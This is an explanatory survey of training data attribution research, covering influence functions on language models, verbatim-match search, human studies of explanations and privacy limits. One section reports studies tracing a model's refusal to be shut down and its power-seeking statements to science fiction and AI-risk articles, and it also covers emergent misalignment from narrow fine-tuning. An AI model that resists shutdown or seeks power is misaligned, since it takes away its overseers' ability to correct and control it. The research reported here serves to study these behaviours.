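Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched a model's entire pretraining data. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million passages of web text and stored a compressed gradient for each passage. The gradients took up 87 terabytes. They used their method, TrackStar, to find the passages that most influenced the model's predictions of 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located.

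For each fact, they checked whether any of the top ten passages stated it. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The table compares TrackStar with BM25, which matches words, and Gecko, which searches for text with a similar meaning.

| Method | Facts stated in the top ten passages | Average rise in the answer's probability |
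|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but training on the passages TrackStar found raised the probability the model gave the fact more than twice as much. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, training on TrackStar's choices raised that probability by 0.90%, compared with 0.52% for sentences already labelled as stating the fact.

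Many of the influential passages matched only part of the fact. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the most influential passage was about a professor in California called Alemayehu Mariam. For the answer that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was a note on a recording by an orchestra from Amsterdam. Others supported the answer indirectly, such as a passage about a man's birth in Amsterdam for a question about his native language. A few were unrelated, such as the top passage for the founding of Cadillac in Detroit, which advertised a podcast about comics and films.

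As models grew and trained for longer, TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often, and the gap between the two kinds of passage narrowed. Chang and colleagues suggest that more capable models depend more on text that contains the fact.

The one-step test favours methods like TrackStar that use gradients, because a gradient predicts the effect of a single small step almost exactly. The test can also underrate a passage that states a fact the model has already learned well. The researchers suspect that TrackStar has the same weakness, which would partly explain why fewer of its top passages stated the fact when the fact was very common.

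### Which kind of document explains an answer?

Someone who asks why the model answered "Addis Ababa" may want to know where the answer came from or whether to believe it. Chang and colleagues suggest that for rare names like this one, the model may guess from associations between names and nationalities. If so, the passage about the professor helps explain the answer, though it is not evidence of where Shumye died. An obituary would be evidence, but finding one in the training data would not show that the model had used it.

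An engineer can also test the explanation in terms of names. If it is correct, the model should give the same answer for other people with Ethiopian names, including some who died elsewhere. An obituary gives no reason to expect this. Influential documents are therefore the right place to look when explaining how a model reached an answer.

When thousands of documents state the same fact, the model's prediction is overdetermined, and each document may have little influence on its own. A ranking of individual influences could therefore put a few loosely related passages above the documents that state the fact. To check whether this has happened, researchers would have to remove all of those documents and retrain the model, as Sindlinger and colleagues did with much smaller models.

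Influential documents can also help explain wrong answers. The model got 1,592 of the facts wrong, and for 28.5% of these, at least one of TrackStar's top passages stated the model's answer. Many of those answers were correct alternatives, such as "actor" instead of "comedian" for Ricky Gervais. A much larger share of the passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing.

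### Finding matching text without claiming a cause

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo language models, and users can look up which phrases of a reply appear word for word in that data. The search, described in *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), covers 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) and takes about four and a half seconds per reply.

The search is fast because the researchers sorted the passages starting at every position in the training text alphabetically in advance. For each word in a reply, the program finds where the text from that word onward would fall in this list, and the longest match is always next to that place. The program keeps the longest and most unusual matching phrases, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and uses BM25 to rank the documents by their similarity to the whole conversation.

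In one example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and its phrase "I'm going on an adventure" also appeared in fan fiction about hobbits. In another, a step in its solution to a competition maths problem appeared word for word in data from a late stage of training.

Liu and colleagues warn that users should not interpret the documents as causes of the reply, or even as evidence for it. The warning is necessary because they search by wording on the rule of thumb that documents with matching text are likely to be influential, and the results of Chang and colleagues show that this rule can be unreliable for facts. A match does establish that the phrase was in the training data, which no influence estimate can do with the same certainty. The lack of a match rules out verbatim copying.

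*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the program to study moral judgements by an OLMo model with 32 billion parameters. Little of the model's output matched the training data. Of the words that did match, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. The decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, so it has less text to match. These figures make wholesale copying unlikely, but they don't identify the documents that shaped the judgements.

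### Do influence functions work on language models?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that they mostly do not. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 20 harmful examples mixed with different numbers of harmless ones. The model then complied with harmful requests, and they checked how often the most influential training example for such a reply was a harmful one. They compared two ways of calculating influence, LiSSA and a faster approximation called DataInf, with a simple search for training examples whose internal representations in the model were similar to the reply's. The table gives the results for Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

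| Harmful share of the data | LiSSA | DataInf | Similar representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

Influence functions also did worse than the simple search at finding examples with the same emotion, grammatical task or hidden trigger phrase as the test input. For emotion and grammar, models trained only on examples chosen by influence performed worse than models trained on examples chosen by similarity.

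Li and colleagues raise three objections to using influence functions on large models. First, damping can outweigh the curvature, so the calculation does little more than compare gradients. Second, it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning has converged. Third, and most fundamentally, influence functions measure changes in parameters, which may not correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless examples and fine-tuning on harmful ones each moved the parameters by 0.13, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded was 0.48% after the former and 90.95% after the latter.

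This last argument is weak, because the influence formula accounts for both the size and the direction of the parameter shift. Two shifts of equal size can have very different estimated effects.

LiSSA's score of 0.3% in the table is far below the 8% expected from guessing, so something must have pushed harmless examples to the top. A few examples with very large gradients could do this. The study's formulas do not divide gradients by their length, a step that Chang and colleagues found can be decisive. A simplified version of their method found a passage stating the fact for 39.3% of facts with this step, but only 1.5% without it.

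The study also didn't test EK-FAC, the method behind the main findings on pretraining. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that EK-FAC best balanced accuracy and computing time among the methods it compared on language modelling. Its accuracy score was 0.612, or 0.523 when the calculation covered only the feed-forward layers, as it did in the work of Grosse and colleagues and Ruis and colleagues.

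In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues concluded from experiments with filtered training data that influence functions generally identify the relevant examples. K-FAC, the simpler relative of EK-FAC, worked best for all four grammatical properties, TrackStar worked best for facts, and comparing gradients without a Hessian was consistently the weakest method. Searching for similar representations did poorly in every setting of *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, so it is not a general replacement for influence functions either. The criticism of influence functions holds for the methods and fine-tuning tasks that Li and colleagues tested, but not in general.

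### Tracing unwanted behaviour to its data

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues had already looked for the sources of worrying replies. Besides the refusal to be shut down, they studied a plan to make as many paperclips as possible while defending the factory against interference, and a statement that the assistant's goal was to gain power and resources. For the largest model, the top-ranked training passages for the refusal were mostly science fiction about humanlike machines, and those for the other two replies were almost all articles about the dangers of powerful AI.

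They interpreted this as evidence that the model was imitating behaviour it had read about rather than working out for itself that survival or power would serve its goals. They called the evidence weak, because an ability to plan could come from so many passages that none would stand out. Nobody retrained the model without the science fiction, so a model that had never read those stories might have refused too.

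*SocialHarmBench* (2025), a collection of socially harmful requests for testing language models, uses EK-FAC to trace harmful completions to training data. The resulting ranking of training examples might suggest that a distorted account of an event came from propaganda. Confirming this would require training a model without the propaganda, because a model with no information about the event might invent something similar.

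Retraining is much easier when the unwanted behaviour comes from fine-tuning. In 2025 Jan Betley and others described emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Concept Influence* (2026) studied this with four datasets, including bad medical advice and incorrect maths solutions. The researchers ranked the examples by their influence on two traits, evil and sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), then retrained models on filtered data to check the ranking. They found that some bad examples produced models with a stronger trait than others did.

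*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, from September 2026, also confirmed its rankings by training. Models trained on examples with high influence scores gave misaligned answers more often than models trained on low-scoring examples. The examples at the top and bottom of the ranking differed between models, so a list made for one model may not work for another.

The researchers could not explain why the top examples mattered more. They scored the examples for properties such as how wrong and how assertive the advice was, and these scores correlated somewhat with influence. But choosing training data by these scores affected misalignment less than choosing it by influence. The influence ranking therefore passes the test that most studies of pretraining skip, but it does not explain the behaviour in general. An engineer could use it to filter this dataset, but not to decide what to leave out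 of a new one.

In their experiments on hidden traits, Rosser and colleagues also confirmed a ranking by replacing a few influential answers with clean ones and training again. All three studies changed fine-tuning data. For pretraining, the closest equivalent is the work of Sindlinger and colleagues on grammar and simple facts in small models. No comparable experiment has tested whether stories about rebellious computers make a large model resist being shut down.

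## Studies of people who are shown training examples

Only an experiment with people can show whether an attribution helps them, even if retraining has shown that it is correct. Someone who understands a model better should be able to predict what it will do. Several research teams have tested explanations by asking people to make such predictions, including one that ran a large study of heatmaps. The same design would suit training examples.

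### Predicting what a classifier will do

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and analysed the answers of about 240 for each of three tasks. Participants studied five images together with a classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. They did this three times. One group saw only the images and predictions while studying. Six groups also saw heatmaps, with a different feature method for each group. An eighth group saw heatmaps that marked the eye-catching parts of an image without using the classifier. Nobody saw a heatmap during the tests, because it might have given away the answer.

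In the first task, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a classifier separated the leaves of two plant families, a task that is very hard for people without training. The third task used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, and the classifier had mislabelled half of the photographs. The table gives each group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the group without heatmaps, so a value above 1 means the heatmaps helped.

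| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covers parts of the image in turn) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Eye-catching parts, ignoring the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

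In the last husky test, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted 84% of the outputs correctly, compared with 63% for those who had seen no heatmaps. Three methods helped significantly with the huskies and three with the leaves, but only SmoothGrad did so with both. With the foxes, no method did better than showing no heatmap.

The researchers also measured how faithful each method was to the classifier by deleting the pixels the method ranked highest and recording how far the classifier's score fell. This deletion score poorly predicted how much a method helped people. Some of the methods that helped least with the huskies and leaves were among the best by this measure. But the deletion score is unreliable, because classifiers react to whatever replaces the deleted pixels, and the comparison covers only six methods. The result is stronger evidence against this way of measuring faithfulness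 than against faithfulness itself.

Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps did not help people with the foxes because they show which part of a photograph the classifier relies on, but not which feature of that part matters. A highlighted ear could matter because it is pointed or because it has a broad base. In line with this, the heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. Training photographs that helped the classifier learn to tell the foxes apart might supply the missing information, since a viewer could compare the ears directly, but the experiment did not test this.

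### Similar photographs instead of heatmaps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 members of the public whether an image classifier's labels were correct. Half judged labels for the everyday objects and animals of ImageNet, and half judged labels for 120 breeds of dog. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, while others saw the three training photographs with the same label that the network represented most similarly to the one being judged. At least 30 people used each kind of explanation.

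| Shown besides the label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap of the pixels that best support the label | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most noticeable object, ignoring the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, users who saw similar photographs were significantly more accurate than those who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps or heatmaps of the most noticeable object. They were also 3.6 percentage points more accurate than users who saw no explanation, but the researchers do not list this difference as significant. Eleven AI experts who tried the ImageNet task also found similar photographs significantly more useful than Grad-CAM.

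In the dog task, people were significantly less accurate with the similar photographs than with no explanation. The photographs always came from the class that the classifier had predicted. Even when that breed was wrong, a person who couldn't tell it from the right one would see three dogs much like the one in question, and might therefore accept the label.

Before each question, all users, including the comparison group, read a short definition of the label and saw three random training photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly with high confidence. The experiment therefore measured how much similar photographs helped people who had already seen typical ones. Similar photographs might have helped more if people had seen no other examples.

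The accuracies are also low for a question with two possible answers. The researchers used equal numbers of correctly labelled photographs, mislabelled photographs, and photographs altered slightly to fool the classifier. If users saw the three kinds equally often, someone who rejected every label would have scored 67%, higher than any group's average for the dogs. The researchers therefore recalculated the results for unaltered photographs, weighting correctly labelled and mislabelled ones by how often each occurs in practice. On ImageNet, people with confidence scores alone reached 84.8%, and those with heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. A simple rule that accepts every label above a fixed confidence scored 80.8%. For the dogs, the rule scored 81.1%, better than people with heatmaps or confidence scores.

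Judging whether a label is correct is a different task from predicting what a classifier will do. People can learn what a lorikeet looks like from three photographs, or perhaps equally well from a field guide to birds, and this can help them spot a wrong label even if they learn nothing about the classifier.

### Similarity as a substitute for influence

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen chose photographs by similarity and did not measure how the classifier would have behaved if trained without them. An example's similarity and the effect of leaving it out can differ, as with B and C in the three-point example. Their experiment therefore tests whether similar examples help people, not whether counterfactuals about training data do.

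Researchers who study music generators often treat similarity as a sign of influence. Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo (2024) compared the output of the generator VampNet with its five million training clips. They used separate neural networks to turn each clip into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its sound, and treated clips with similar embeddings as similar in sound. They then asked people to listen to the matches. Their companion page, Exploring Musical Roots' *Subjective Listening Evaluation Examples*, gives the method's assumption that output closely resembling a training clip was "presumably" influenced by it.

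Listeners can confirm that two pieces of music sound alike, but not that one influenced the other. The generated piece might resemble a song because both use a chord sequence found in thousands of other clips. Like BM25, the search ignores the model, so it would return the same song for a generator that produced the same melody without training on that song.

*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), a paper on attribution in music, treats estimates of a training work's influence and searches for works that resemble the output as different kinds of evidence. A third approach records which music the system used as input for a particular piece, which requires neither an estimate nor a search. According to *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (2025), researchers typically use similarity when they have no access to the model, and the results then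 depend entirely on the network that produces the embeddings. If that network represents rhythm well but singing poorly, a similarity search would miss a copied voice.

Finding similar examples can be useful to a user even if they didn't influence the model's output. *Lay Stakeholder Centric Sociotechnical Mechanisms For Addressing the Impacts of Generative AI* (Barnett, 2025) describes an experiment, then in progress, that tests whether an interface built on the VampNet search makes musicians and other users better informed about the music they generate. One of Barnett's concerns is that people infringe copyright because they don't know what their "new" song resembles. A musician about to release a song would want to hear the most similar existing songs, whether or not the generator had learned from them. But the interface would mislead the musician if it presented those songs as the ones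 the generator had drawn on.

### Examples chosen for what the user wants to know

*AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing influence. Its method estimates the influence of every training example and sorts the examples into four groups, by whether they support or oppose the prediction and whether they have the predicted label. Within each group, it keeps only the examples with unusually large influence. It then selects a small set of these, favouring examples that resemble the input and differ from one another.

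Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "fish". Influential training images of fish may support the label because they resemble the photograph, and influential images of dogs may support it because they look different. Other images of fish and dogs may count against it. Which of these groups users see depends on what they want to know.

| Purpose | Examples shown |
|---|---|
| Understand a correct prediction | Supporting examples with either label |
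| Investigate a wrong prediction | Supporting and opposing examples with either label |
| Clarify an ambiguous case | Supporting examples with the predicted label and opposing ones with the other label |

AIDE provides the contrast that people look for in an explanation. For a spam message about a secret admirer, the four training examples with the largest estimated influence were nearly identical copies of it, so the user could learn from them only that such messages count as spam. AIDE also showed ordinary messages, including one about a date on Sunday, so that the user could see how the classifier separated them from spam.

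Contrast also helped explain why the classifier had labelled a photograph of a fish "dog". People appeared in the supporting dog photographs but not in the supporting fish photographs, which suggested that the classifier associated people with dogs. In a small but useful check of this guess, the researchers looked at other misclassified fish and found people in those photographs too.

In the user study, 33 unpaid volunteers, from master's students to professors, saw explanations and said whether they agreed with statements about those explanations. The table gives the share who agreed that the explanation helped them understand the prediction.

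| Prediction | Experts and advanced users | Intermediate users and beginners |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 88% | 87% |
| Wrong | 88% | 67% |
| Ambiguous | 69% | 73% |

These figures show that most volunteers liked the explanations, but not that they understood the classifier. Nematov and colleagues mention the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand a complex system. The study had no comparison group because the researchers feared that volunteers would guess which method they preferred. They could have avoided this by giving each volunteer only one kind of explanation, as the two larger studies did, but they considered their sample too small.

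The captions may also have contributed to volunteers' feeling that they understood the predictions. One caption read, "It's a Fish! Because it looks like these Fish." An influence estimate does not establish this reason, because the training images could have influenced the classifier through the water around the fish. A volunteer who believed the caption would then have felt that they understood the prediction while being wrong about it.

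Even this study did not isolate influence. The formula that selects the examples gives similarity a weight of 0.8 and influence a weight of 0.2, and the researchers did not check their influence estimates by retraining. To test the counterfactual idea, an experiment would need to show one group the examples whose removal had the largest measured effects, another group the most similar examples, and a third group random ones. All three groups would then predict the model's outputs on new inputs, as in the study by Colin and colleagues. The removal effects would be easy to measure for a small model that takes seconds to retrain. If the first two groups did equally well, there would be little reason to calculate influence for this purpose, since similarity is much easier to compute.

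### What developers ask for

For *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) asked people what they wanted before testing any method. In 2023 they interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in areas such as health care, personnel and self-driving vehicles, none of whom had heard of training data attribution.

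Six of the ten interviewees built models and four used them. The developers spent much of their time on data, since they often took a standard network with standard settings and improved the results by fixing the training data. Two personnel workers who used chatbots had little interest in training data. One user in health care was curious about how the system worked but had no time to look into it. The users' main difficulty was knowing when to trust a system. The researchers concluded that attribution suits developers better than users, although four users are too few to show what users in general want. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023), which probably draws on the same interviews, reports that people liked the idea of attribution overall.

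In 2024 the researchers surveyed 31 people with experience of developing models. Each participant tried a mock debugging tool in two imaginary jobs, one on an app that identifies birds and one on an app that scores borrowers. The tool showed an error and the training examples relevant to it. Participants could define the relevant examples as those that would have the most effect if removed, relabeled or given ten times the weight. They could measure the effect by the loss or by one of two probabilities, and view between one and ten examples.

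Most attribution research estimates how removing one example changes the loss. The developers showed no significant preference for removal over the other two changes, or for the loss over the probabilities. They clearly preferred to see ten examples, the most the tool allowed, so some might have wanted more.

Which change to the training data interviewees wanted to examine depended on what they thought had gone wrong. A developer who suspects a wrong label wants to know the effect of correcting it, while one who thinks the model was trained on too few examples of a rare bird wants to know the effect of giving those examples more weight. An interviewee in medicine, where records are scarce, preferred correcting data to removing it. Some interviewees wanted to find faulty examples, and others wanted to see examples similar to the one in question, for which a similarity search would be enough.

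The survey recorded which information developers chose, but not whether it helped them. Nobody had to repair a model, so a setting that few people chose might still lead to better repairs. In a follow-up, researchers could plant errors in a dataset and count how many of the errors developers fix with each setting.

### Who can act on the explanation

Unlike a developer, a refused loan applicant can't change the training data. They can change only their own circumstances, and the bank's records of other borrowers determine how much they have to change.

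Suppose a bank uses the line through A, B and C to score applicants. The input is income in units of £10,000, each point is a past borrower, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 4. An applicant who earns £20,000 scores 3.286, so the bank refuses the loan.

| Training data | Applicant's score | Income needed for a loan | Rise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 3.29 | £24,300 | £4,300 |
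| Without A | 3.38 | £23,600 | £3,600 |
| Without B | 3.80 | £21,100 | £1,100 |
| Without C | 2.00 | £40,000 | £20,000 |

With record B in the data, the applicant needs a rise in income about four times as large as without it. Testing only the decision would show no effect from any record, because the bank would refuse the applicant whichever single record was removed. The advice "earn £4,300 more" is useful to the applicant because it treats the data as fixed. A regulator who wants to know whether the bank asks too much of people should examine how the data produced that figure.

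The records might still be useful to an applicant. If B's record contained a mistake, the applicant could ask the bank to correct it and recalculate the score. But the bank would first have to disclose the record, and someone would have to notice the mistake.

People whose work is in the training data have other aims. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) point out that people who create training data for language models have little say in how companies use it and gain little from it. Users cannot tell whether an answer is trustworthy or infringes someone's rights. The researchers argue that these groups need to negotiate what attribution is for. A list of influential documents might help a writer who wants payment, but may not help a reader check an answer.

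### Secret data and private records

People outside the company that built a model usually cannot see its training data, so they cannot search it for similar examples or estimate the influence of particular ones. If the company shares the data but not the model, outsiders can run the search but cannot calculate influence from the model's gradients. For music, *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* argues that a list of the works used in training would itself support accountability and would allow people to consider payment for that use separately. Such a list would show that a company used a song, but not how the song affected any output.

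A company willing to explain its predictions may be unable to show the training examples, because they can contain private information. Nematov and colleagues print real text messages as explanations. In one, the sender accuses someone of taking their phone number from an employer's paperwork. These messages come from a public collection, but a phone company that used its customers' messages this way would show private conversations to strangers.

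Even without a name, a hospital record with more than a hundred entries can identify a patient to anyone who knows a few of them. Knowing that someone's record is in a dataset of diabetic patients also reveals that they have diabetes. Unusual records carry the greatest risk because they are the easiest to recognise, and they are also likely to rank high when a prediction depends on only a few examples.

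An explanation that describes a group can avoid showing anyone's record. In Koh and Liang's hospital data, a parent would learn more from "the model had seen only four young children, and three of them had returned to hospital" than from the four records themselves. But a summary of so few people can still reveal private information about one of them. If all four had returned, anyone who knew that a certain child was in the data would also know that the child had returned to hospital.
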